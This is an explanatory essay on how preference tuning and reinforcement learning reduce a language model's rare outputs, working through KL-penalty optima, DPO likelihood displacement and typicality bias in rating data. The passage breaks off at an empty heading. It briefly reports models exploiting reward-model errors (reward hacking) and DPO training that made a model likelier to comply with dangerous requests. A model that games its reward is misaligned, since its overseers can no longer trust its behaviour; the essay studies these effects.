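# Can fine-tuning remove a language model's rare outputs, and what does favouring common responses cost?

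## What a model's rare outputs are and how fine-tuning changes them

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any piece of text, how likely each possible continuation is. Developers first produce a base model by training the network to predict text from a very large collection, most of it from the web. They then fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on smaller, chosen sets of data so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Much of this fine-tuning relies on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. It makes the responses that people rate well more likely, and these tend to be common ones. Harmful and faulty responses become rarer as a result, but minority opinions, little-known facts and odd but workable solutions can become rarer too.

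### From a prompt to a probability for every response

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model generates the next token. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A matrix multiplication turns that list into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

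The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion, so almost every individual long response is rare, even an ordinary one. In practice, the combined probability of a class of responses, such as all those that contain working instructions for a poison, usually matters more than the probability of any single response. The probabilities of all possible responses to one prompt form the model's output distribution. Its tail is the large set of responses that each have low probability, and its support is the set of responses whose probability is above zero.

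A softmax model gives every token a positive probability, because e raised to any finite power is positive, however negative the token's score. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*, every finite response the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability too, and so is in the model's support.

Base training also discourages zero probabilities. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, note that the training loss on an observed word grows without limit as the model's probability for that word approaches zero. Ruling out a word that then appears is therefore the worst possible error, and the safe course is to leave a little probability on every word in every context. Exact zeros are mathematically possible, however. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability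 Simplex*, derive softmax as the best compromise between high scores and a bonus for spreading probability out, whose pull becomes infinitely strong near zero. Replacing that bonus with a quadratic penalty produces sparsemax, which gives low-scoring tokens exactly zero, though softmax remains the standard choice.

### What temperature and top-p do

Whoever runs a model can reshape the distribution when sampling each token, without any training. One control is temperature (τ), which divides every score before the softmax. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced another, called top-p or nucleus sampling. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets all other probabilities to zero and rescales those in the group to sum to one.

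Suppose the text so far is "For breakfast she had a bowl of" and the vocabulary has only four tokens. "Cereal" and "porridge" are the usual continuations. "Toast" is a mistake, since toast isn't served in a bowl. "Congee", a rice porridge, is correct but uncommon in English text. The scores below are invented, but the first three match a worked example by Ji and colleagues.

| Token | Score | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Top-p, p = 0.97 |
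|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cereal | 3 | 69.6% | 87.9% | 50.9% | 73.1% | 70.5% |
| porridge | 2 | 25.6% | 11.9% | 30.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |
| toast | 0 | 3.5% | 0.22% | 11.4% | 0 | 3.5% |
| congee | −1 | 1.3% | 0.03% | 6.9% | 0 | 0 |

Changing the temperature changes the words' probabilities but leaves them all above zero. Halving it makes the mistake, "toast", about 16 times rarer and the correct word, "congee", about 43 times rarer. Top-p sampling can reduce probabilities to zero, but at p = 0.9 it removes both words, and at p = 0.97 it removes only the correct one. No value of p would remove the mistake and keep the correct word. Finlayson and colleagues observe that when a model gives a poor token more probability than a good one, no cut-off can drop the poor token and keep the good one. Their own method sometimes can, but only by using further information about the structure of the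 model's output layer.

The same thing happens in real models. After the words "My name", GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "is" a probability of 0.96. Hewitt and colleagues show that top-p at 0.95 therefore excludes "was" and every other alternative. They also show that after "Donald", it leaves only "Trump".

A good reason to accept this loss is that Holtzman and colleagues found text sampled from GPT-2's full distribution to be incoherent. They attributed this to tens of thousands of improbable tokens that are, together, sampled too often. If each token in a response has a 1% chance of being one of these, a 200-token response has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

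However, the zeros come from the sampling program, and changing its settings brings the missing tokens back. Fine-tuning changes the scores and can make them very low, but a finite score always gives a positive probability.

### The stages of fine-tuning

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates the effect of fine-tuning with one prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then rambled about the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. After fine-tuning, most of the rambling continuations that the base model might have produced are rare.

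Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good example responses and continue training the model to predict the next token, computing the loss only on the response. Each step raises the probability of the example's tokens and lowers the combined probability of all other tokens by the same amount, because probabilities sum to one. SFT includes no examples of what to avoid. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, used about 10,000 examples at this stage, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

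Training on preferences requires a number for how good a response is. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they choose, and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model, altered to output a single score. Training it widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The score doesn't show why a response was rejected, so one rejected for being false and one rejected for being dull both get low scores.

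In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained against it for too long learns to exploit its errors. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which grows as the output distribution moves away from that of the reference model, the model before preference tuning. The strength of the penalty, β, controls how much rarer a badly scored response can become, and the reward dominates when β is small.

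Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, has the same goal but needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model on the recorded pairs to raise the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. The pairs are usually fixed in advance, so if a rare response appears in none of them, its probability changes only as a side effect of training on other responses.

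Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. Lambert dates the name to Tülu 3 in 2024 and credits DeepSeek's R1 model with making the method popular. Developers have since devoted a growing share of their computing to it. Several now train specialist models this way (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then train one final model to combine their skills.

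Training with a correct checker can still narrow a model's outputs, even though the checker does not mark down unusual solutions for their style. According to *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026), raising the probability of one correct solution lowers the probability of every token that was not sampled, including tokens that lead to other correct solutions. Those tokens are then sampled less often, so training has fewer chances to raise their probability again. The paper reports that the single most likely path captures 83.84% of correct reasoning steps, and concludes that training is bound to eliminate the remaining 16% or so. That conclusion is too strong, because a softmax model never gives a step zero probability, although the steps may become so improbable that they never appear in practice.

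### Harmful, mistaken and merely unusual outputs

Some rare outputs are harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of instructions for making chlorine gas, which a tuned model may refuse to give on most attempts but still produce on a few. Other rare outputs are mistaken. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the plausible but false statement that Barack Obama was born on January 1, 1958. Others are valid but unusual, such as an unrhymed poem in reply to a request for a poem. Tuned models have refused to write unrhymed verse or steered it back towards rhyme, according to *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website.

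A training method that lowers the probability of every rare output makes the unrhymed poem less likely along with the false date and the chlorine recipe. Lowering the probability of outputs that raters mark down is an improvement only if the raters mark down false and dangerous outputs, and not those that are merely unfamiliar.

Kalavasis and colleagues give this problem a mathematical form. A generator sees examples from an unknown language K, which represents everything correct and belongs to a known list of candidate languages. The generator is consistent if, after enough examples, it produces only unseen members of K. It has breadth if it can eventually produce all of them. For example, a program that only prints "I am a language model" makes no errors but has no breadth. They prove that, for most interesting lists of candidates, no generator that works token by token can achieve both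 consistency and breadth from correct examples alone. A generator that also receives negative examples, meaning strings labelled as outside K, can achieve both for any countable list.

Later work qualifies the first half of that result. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, construct a generator that eventually makes no errors and still covers a positive share of K, so validity does not require giving up all breadth. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) studies how much breadth a given list of candidates allows.

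These theorems do not transfer directly to fine-tuning. They concern what a generator can produce at all, and by their definitions an untruncated softmax model has full breadth and no consistency because it can produce anything. I think the point about negative examples, that somebody has to mark the wrong outputs as wrong, still applies. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after base training could provide such examples. Preference pairs do so only partly, because the rejected response may be entirely correct and merely less liked.

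### Impossible, negligible or less varied

The claim that fine-tuning has "removed" an output can mean that the output is impossible, that it is too rare to matter, or that the model's ordinary responses have become alike. Evidence about one of these is little help in judging the others.

An output is impossible only if its probability is zero, and fine-tuning alone does not lower it to zero. Top-p sampling can exclude a particular token at a particular point, but the model may still be able to express the same content in other words.

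Whether an output is too rare to matter depends on the number of queries. If each of n independent queries has a probability p of producing it, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a one-in-a-million harmful response and a model that receives a million queries a day. The model would produce one harmful response a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. A test of a thousand queries would very probably find none. Jones and colleagues stress this gap between evaluation sets, which typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, and deployed models, which receive billions.

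By the same arithmetic, a probability that is too high for a harmful output can be too low for a useful one. A harmful response matters if any user obtains it, but an unusual correct answer helps only the person who asked, who may read one response or ten. If each response has a one-in-a-million chance of containing that answer, ten responses give a chance of about one in 100,000. Wu and colleagues describe such correct solutions as effectively invisible, although they remain in the model's support.

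How similar a model's ordinary responses are depends more on the bulk of its distribution than on the far tail. Mode collapse usually means that a model concentrates on one or a few responses where many would be acceptable. Kalavasis and colleagues instead use the term for a generator that cannot produce some valid strings at all, whereas a softmax model that has collapsed in the usual sense still can. *Generative AI mode collapse* adds that raising the temperature stops helping. This can happen with softmax because, if the leading token's logit is 20 points above the next, doubling the temperature from 1 still leaves the runner-up with less than one chance in 20,000. Collapse is visible only across many responses to the same prompt. It doesn't make a model safe, because a model that tells the same story to 99 users in 100 can have the same one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response as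 a model that tells each user a different story.

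## How preference tuning lowers the probability of rare outputs

A short formula describes the output distribution that best balances RLHF's reward against its KL penalty. We can use it to calculate how much preference tuning should lower the probability of a harmful response, and how much probability an unusual but good response should lose as well. Trained models only approximate this distribution, and the approximation causes some of their loss of variety.

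### The distribution that training aims at

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the tuned model gives to response y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and R(y) the reward. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the tuned model's own responses, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times this divergence:

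Σ π(y) · [R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find the maximum by rearranging the expression. R(y) equals β ln exp(R(y)/β), so the reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref(y):

−β Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β))]

The products π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into a distribution:

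π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then β ln Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on the tuned model π. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximises the objective.

Because an exponential is always positive, every response that the reference model could give, harmful or useful, keeps a positive probability as long as rewards are finite and β is above zero. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) prove this in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, where they analyse a model that learns to write subtly wrong reasoning steps for a second model to catch. Their derivation also shows that zero probability is never optimal, because the benefit of restoring a little probability to a response grows without limit as its probability approaches zero.

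*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-tuning methods, states that without the penalty, the optimal model gives the highest-scoring response every time. Giving any probability to a lower-scoring response reduces the average reward, however small the gap. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any division of the probability among them is optimal, including giving all of it to one.

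Between these extremes, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β ln Z. This threshold is close to the reference model's average reward when β is large, and rises towards the highest available reward as β shrinks. A small β therefore lowers the probability of nearly every response, including good ones that score slightly below the best. The effect depends only on the size of β relative to the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the same β can lower the probability of many more responses in one training run than in another.

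### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, with the invented probabilities and rewards below. To find the optimum at β = 0.1, we multiply each reference probability by exp(10R). This gives about 15,419 for the common response, 596 for the unusual one, 2 for the poor one and 0.00000005 for the harmful one. Dividing each by the total gives the optimal probabilities in the last column.

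| Response | Reference model | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common, good | 70% | 1.0 | 76.7% | 96.3% |
| unusual, good | 20% | 0.8 | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| poor | 9.9% | 0.3 | 5.4% | 0.012% |
| harmful | 0.1% | −1.0 | 0.015% | 3 in a trillion |

At β = 1, a service that received this prompt a million times a day would still give the harmful response about 150 times a day. At β = 0.1, it would do so about once in a thousand years. But the probability of the unusual response also falls, from one in five to about one in 27, even though its reward is only 0.2 below the best. At this β, only responses with a reward above about 0.97 gain probability.

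The harmful response's very low probability depends on the reward model scoring it correctly. If the reward model fails to penalise the harm in a polite, well-organised answer and gives it 0.5, its probability at β = 0.1 is about 1 in 108,000, or nine responses a day at a million queries a day. Cutting β to 0.025 would bring it back to about 3 in a trillion, but the unusual good response would fall to about 1 in 10,400, because a smaller β magnifies every difference in reward, whether or not it reflects real quality.

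With a worse error, tuning makes the harmful response more likely. If the reward model gives that response 1.2, more than any other, its probability rises from 0.1% to about 1% at β = 0.1 and to more than 99.999% at β = 0.01. Developers who distrust their reward model therefore have a reason to use a larger β, even though it leaves correctly scored harmful responses more likely than a smaller β would.

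### Tuning as Bayesian inference

The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. The reference model supplies the prior, exp(R(y)/β) represents the evidence from the reward, and π* is the resulting posterior. For any two responses a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

The odds after tuning are the odds before tuning multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β.

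This view helps us judge whether a given β is reasonable. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that a rater prefers a to b are exp(R(a) − R(b)). If the rewards keep that scale, the gap of 0.2 between the two good responses means that about 55% of raters prefer the common one, at odds of 1.22 to 1. Tuning multiplies the model's odds of giving the common response rather than the other by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 this factor is 1.22, which counts the raters' preference once. At β = 0.1 it is 7.4, because tuning counts the same preference ten times, as though it were ten independent pieces of evidence.

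GX-Chen and colleagues show how extreme this effect becomes at settings developers often use. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy at β = 0.001 is more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely to produce the higher-reward response. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of raters prefer that response. No realistic amount of rating data could justify so large a difference in probability, and an accidental gap in reward would have the same effect as a real one.

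A rare response can also overtake a common one if its reward is higher. The two are equally likely at the optimum when the reward gap equals β times the difference between their log probabilities under the reference model. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one good option had a reward of 0.75, and another, about 6.7 times rarer, had a reward of 1.0. The formula predicts a crossover at β ≈ 0.132, and the preferred option did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Preference tuning multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that can favour either response, so it has no built-in penalty for rarity.

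### Equal rewards and the case of correct answers

If two responses have the same reward, the exponential factor is one, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model for every β. This is the second main result of GX-Chen and colleagues. It applies to training with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer usually earns 1 and every incorrect answer 0. Lowering β makes correct answers more likely as a group but doesn't change how likely a rare correct answer is relative to a common one.

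Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, 0.99% by a standard method and 0.01% by an unusual one. As β approaches zero, the optimal probabilities of the two methods approach 99% and 1%, respectively. Both methods become 100 times more common, so the unusual one is still 99 times rarer than the standard one. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, the limit is the base model with its incorrect answers filtered out and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged.

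GX-Chen and colleagues count this outcome as a failure of diversity because they want all high-reward responses to have high probability. They describe collapse as a natural consequence of the objective. That is fair when rewards are unequal and β is small, but too strong when rewards are equal, because the optimum then preserves the reference model's imbalance among correct answers without increasing it. If training with equal rewards makes an unusual correct solution rarer than it was in the base model, the cause is the training process, not the target distribution.

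### Whether the KL penalty protects variety

Several papers describe the penalty as a safeguard for diversity. Raheja and Pochhi say that one of its purposes is to keep responses varied, and Juneja and colleagues call the full-support result "avoidance of mode collapse". The four-response example is a counterexample to Juneja and colleagues' description, because at β = 0.1 every response remains possible but one has 96.3% of the probability.

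Better evidence that a KL penalty protects variety comes from Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They trained a very small, single-layer language model to find routes through a network of 100 points, rewarding any valid route. Without the penalty, the model kept losing variety after it reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, until it produced only one route for each pair of start and end points, even in 100 attempts. With the penalty, it still found many routes but made more mistakes on the training problems. A stronger penalty gave more variety and lower accuracy.

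So training with the penalty preserves more variety than training without it. How much more depends on β, the reward gaps and how varied the reference model was. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove. Raheja and Pochhi also attribute mode collapse to overly strong KL penalties, but their formula implies the reverse, because a larger β moves the optimum back towards the reference model.

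The penalty also preserves both good and bad responses. In the example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases the probability of the unusual good response from 3.7% to 17.9%, but it makes the harmful response about 50 million times more likely. Whether that trade-off is reasonable depends partly on what the reference distribution is for. On the Bayesian view, it contains knowledge about language and the world that a fallible reward model should not easily override. On a competing view, the penalty is a practical restraint on exploiting the reward model's errors, a model should give its best answer, and developers who want ten different answers should reward the differences directly. The second view is hard to dispute for a question with one right answer, but it is less convincing for a request for a poem, where a tiny difference in score is a poor reason to give everyone the same one.

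### The dispute over reverse and forward KL

A common explanation for lost variety is the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Reverse KL averages over the model's own responses, so it heavily penalises a model for producing responses that are very unlikely under the target distribution, but only mildly for leaving out part of the target. Forward KL averages over the target's responses and heavily penalises omissions. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". The rearranged objective above amounts to minimising reverse KL from the model to π*, and Kruszewski and colleagues blame this for the narrow outputs of models trained with reinforcement learning.

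GX-Chen and colleagues reject that account because the textbook behaviour appears when the model is too simple to match the target. Fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks by minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it across both. A model flexible enough to represent both peaks reproduces them at the minimum of either divergence, which they confirm in simulations that give each option its own probability. A language model is much closer to the flexible case.

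The other reason given in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026) is that the penalty measures distance from the reference model, whereas the textbook account of mode-seeking and mass-covering concerns distance from the target. Replacing the reverse-KL penalty with a forward one changes the target, but the new target still keeps equally rewarded responses in the same ratio as in the reference model. The paper describes the penalty's role as "more nuanced" than generic mode-seeking or mass-covering because the penalty affects both the target and the divergence that training minimises.

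This argument is right about the optimum, but training may stop short of it. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem-proving model towards one fixed target, using a range of divergences between reverse and forward KL. The resulting models differed in how often a single attempt succeeded and in how many theorems they proved at least once in 256 attempts. All these divergences have the same minimum, so the choice would have made no difference if training had reached it. The direction of the divergence can therefore matter for models that stop short of their target, although it does not explain the target's shape.

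### How reinforcement learning misses the optimum

The formula assumes that training scores every possible response, but the algorithm scores only those the model generates. Once a harmful response is too rare to be generated during training, any further decline in its probability depends almost entirely on what the model learns from other responses. A calculated probability of 3 in a trillion is what unlimited training would produce, not an estimate for any real model.

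Stopping training early has a similar effect. In the simplest case, where a model has a separate score for each response, the average update to a score is proportional to that response's current probability, so the scores of rare responses change slowly. A run that ends after a fixed number of steps can leave the model closer to the reference distribution than the formula implies, with more of both the useful and the harmful rare responses.

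Random sampling can also push a model past the optimum, towards less variety. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, rewarding both answers equally. At the optimum, the two answers would keep their original ratio. Yet across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most collapsed to 1, the likelier answer at the start. This implies that some collapsed to 2, which an objective that preserves the original ratio cannot explain.

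*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits this result. If a model gives 1 and 2 equal probability and generates eight answers, five might be 1 and three might be 2. Rewarding every answer equally would then make 1 slightly more likely. The next batch comes from the changed model, so the imbalance carries over, and later batches may enlarge or reverse it. On average neither answer gains, but a run that drifts far enough towards one answer almost stops generating the other and has little chance to recover. If this drift were the only cause, the answer that was likelier at the start would take over in most runs and the other in some, as happened in the experiment.

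Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for repeated training on a model's own outputs. The average update is zero, but expected entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, still falls under a condition on how each update changes the distribution. They found the same downward trend when they penalised every response equally instead of rewarding it, so the fall in entropy does not depend on favouring high-probability answers. Subtracting an average reward before each update, a standard way of reducing noise, slowed the decline.

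Some of the measured decline in variety is a loss of incorrect answers. Huang and colleagues found that incorrect answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. A model that becomes more accurate therefore becomes less varied overall, even if the relative frequencies of its correct methods stay the same.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with and without a KL penalty, then gave it many attempts at each test problem. Training without a penalty gave better results on problems similar to the training set, but performance collapsed on a much harder set. A strong ordinary penalty limited the loss of variety in the model's answers but also reduced the gain in reward. A penalty applied only to shifts among correct answers allowed higher accuracy at a similar level of variety. This suggests that an ordinary KL penalty limits reward in large part because it also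 holds the model to its old rate of mistakes.

### How DPO moves probability to unintended responses

DPO aims at the same optimum. Solving the formula for the reward gives R(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. The reward gap between a chosen response w and a rejected response l is then

β ln(π*(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π*(l)/π_ref(l))

because Z cancels again. DPO puts the tuned model's own probabilities into this expression and adjusts them until the gap predicts the raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry model. If the preferences really follow that model and the data cover every response well enough, the result is π*. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that methods relying on fixed pairs need such coverage for all the responses a model might learn to give, whereas reinforcement learning, which generates its own data, needs it only for those the optimal model would give.

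Real preference data rarely meet these conditions. Many pairs have only one recorded choice, which doesn't show whether 45% of raters might have chosen differently. DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling however wide the gap becomes, so a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately would push the rejected response's probability towards zero whatever the value of β. Raheja and Pochhi argue that DPO overfits more easily than RLHF partly because it enforces the KL constraint only at its optimum, not during training.

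The loss also depends only on the relative change in the two probabilities. If the chosen and rejected responses each start at 10%, and training lowers the chosen one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.01%, the chosen response becomes 500 times as likely as the rejected one. The loss improves even though both responses have become rarer. Almost 15 percentage points of probability have moved to responses outside the pair. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report DPO lowering both probabilities.

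Whether this does harm depends on where the lost probability goes. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that it can go to responses with the opposite meaning. For example, a training pair might contain two refusals of the same dangerous request, one better worded than the other. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal can also lower that of the chosen one, because the two are similar, and the model may become more likely to comply. The paper traces such failures to pairs whose two responses have similar representations inside the model. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses from the training data prevented these failures.

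Displacement can also harm accuracy. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Few possible responses to such problems are correct, so when a correct answer loses probability, wrong answers are likely to gain it.

Another effect pushes probability towards what the model already finds most likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarises the account by Ren and Sutherland, who call it squeezing. When a training step lowers a rejected token's score, it raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability, so the leading token gains most. Take the earlier example of "For breakfast she had a bowl of", and suppose that training marks down only "toast", the mistake. One step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, has these results:

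| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| cereal | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| porridge | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| toast | 3.5% | 0.75% |
| congee | 1.3% | 0.74% |

The mistake becomes much rarer, as intended. But "congee", a correct word that nobody rejected, loses more than 40% of its probability, and "porridge" loses about a quarter. Only the most common word becomes more likely. A real update changes the network's shared parameters, so its effects are less regular. Still, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in Pythia-410M, a small language model trained on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Probability concentrated on outputs the model already favoured. Chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, and probability fell most severely in regions where it was already low.

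Developers can limit displacement by adding a supervised fine-tuning term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used such a term and reports little decline in the probability of chosen responses, but it did not test whether a decline would have appeared without the term. Even when the term works, it supports only the responses marked as chosen in the data.

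## Why preference data favour familiar responses

If two responses earn the same reward, preference tuning should leave the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. But the reward comes from people's choices, and people may slightly prefer a familiar response to an unusual one of the same quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) and argue that it is a basic cause of mode collapse. They cite psychological research showing that people come to like what they meet often, and that easy-to-read text seems truer and better.

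### How tuning magnifies a small preference

Zhang and colleagues split the reward into a response's real quality, R_true(y), and a term for familiarity:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

The log-probability stands in for familiarity, because a model trained on a very large amount of text gives high probability to text that resembles it. The strength of the bias is α. In the formula for the optimum, the familiarity term becomes exp(α ln π_ref(y)/β), which is π_ref(y) to the power α/β. It combines with the π_ref(y) already there, so the optimum is proportional to

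π_ref(y)^γ · exp(R_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than one, so raising the probabilities to the power γ and rescaling them widens the ratio between any two that differ. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it acts on single tokens instead of whole responses.

Suppose someone asks for a joke, and the reference model gives a common joke 80% and an equally good but unusual one 20%. Let α be 0.1. The common joke's reward is then higher by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this means that 53.5% of raters choose it. Without the bias, the odds would stay at 4 to 1 whatever the value of β. With it, they become:

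| β | γ | Odds, common to unusual | Probability of the unusual joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.6 to 1 | 17.9% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 64 to 1 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 4.2 million to 1 | 0.00002% |

A better reward model would not remove the bias, because it is trained to predict raters' choices. A perfect one would reproduce the gap of 0.14, and a perfect optimiser would then reach exactly the odds in the table. More data would only make the estimate of 53.5% more precise. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that such effects persist as preference datasets grow. DPO has the same optimum, so the bias affects it too.

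Whether the result is mode collapse depends on the ratio of α to β. At β = 1, the unusual joke loses very little probability, so the paper is right to say that the bias "may" lead to mode collapse even under perfect conditions. In a web summary of the paper, Zhang and colleagues write that it "will still lead to mode collapse", which is too strong.

The bias also makes it harder for a better but unusual response to win. To overtake the common joke, the unusual one now needs a quality lead of (α + β) ln 4 instead of β ln 4. At β = 0.1, that is 0.28 instead of 0.14, and the required lead never falls below 0.14, however small β is.

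Rare harmful responses lose probability in the same way. In the earlier four-response example, the reference model was 700 times as likely to give the common response as the harmful one. A γ of 2 raises that ratio to 490,000, before accounting for any difference in quality. But because this effect depends only on frequency, it would also make a dangerous home remedy more likely if many websites repeat it, and a correct warning less likely if few of them carry it.

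### Measuring the bias in preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for typicality bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They computed each response's average log-probability per token under each of two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then used logistic regression to predict which response in a pair got the higher helpfulness rating, based on the difference between the two responses' averages.

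The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating. With all 28,283 pairs and the difference in correctness as a second predictor, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

Most of the other datasets they examined have no separate correctness ratings. For four of these, they counted how often the preferred response was also the more likely one under five smaller base models. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence, because the same result would appear if raters preferred correct responses and those were more likely. One of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, also takes its labels from GPT-4, so it provides little evidence about human raters.

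The HelpSteer estimates of α have to be divided by the response's length in tokens before they can be used in the formula for γ, because they describe the effect of the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 becomes about 0.003. With β = 0.1, this lowers γ from 6.7 to 1.03, which is a very slight sharpening. With β = 0.001, which is within the range developers use, γ is nearly 4. For a joke of ten tokens, γ is about 1.6 at β = 0.1. The HelpSteer test is therefore good evidence that the bias exists, but the effect of the bias on a tuned model could be anywhere from negligible to severe.

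The formula also uses the base model as the reference model. Preference tuning usually starts from an SFT model instead, and the bias then multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by a power of the base model's.

### How reward models exaggerate raters' preferences

Real reward models add their own errors. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 response pairs from a dataset used to train many reward models. When only one response had a structured format, such as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The corresponding figure for jargon was 54.4%.

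Bharadwaj and colleagues then had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They had four reward models and three general-purpose models judge the responses, and compared the verdicts with the majority vote of three people. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models disagreed with people least about structure, which both liked, and more than half the time about jargon and vagueness. Across the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' (+0.36).

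These features are not the same as high probability, so the experiment doesn't measure typicality bias. But it suggests that a reward model can turn a weak pattern in its training data into a strong preference. If so, the reward model's α could be higher than the raters'.

### Scores for responses that people like equally

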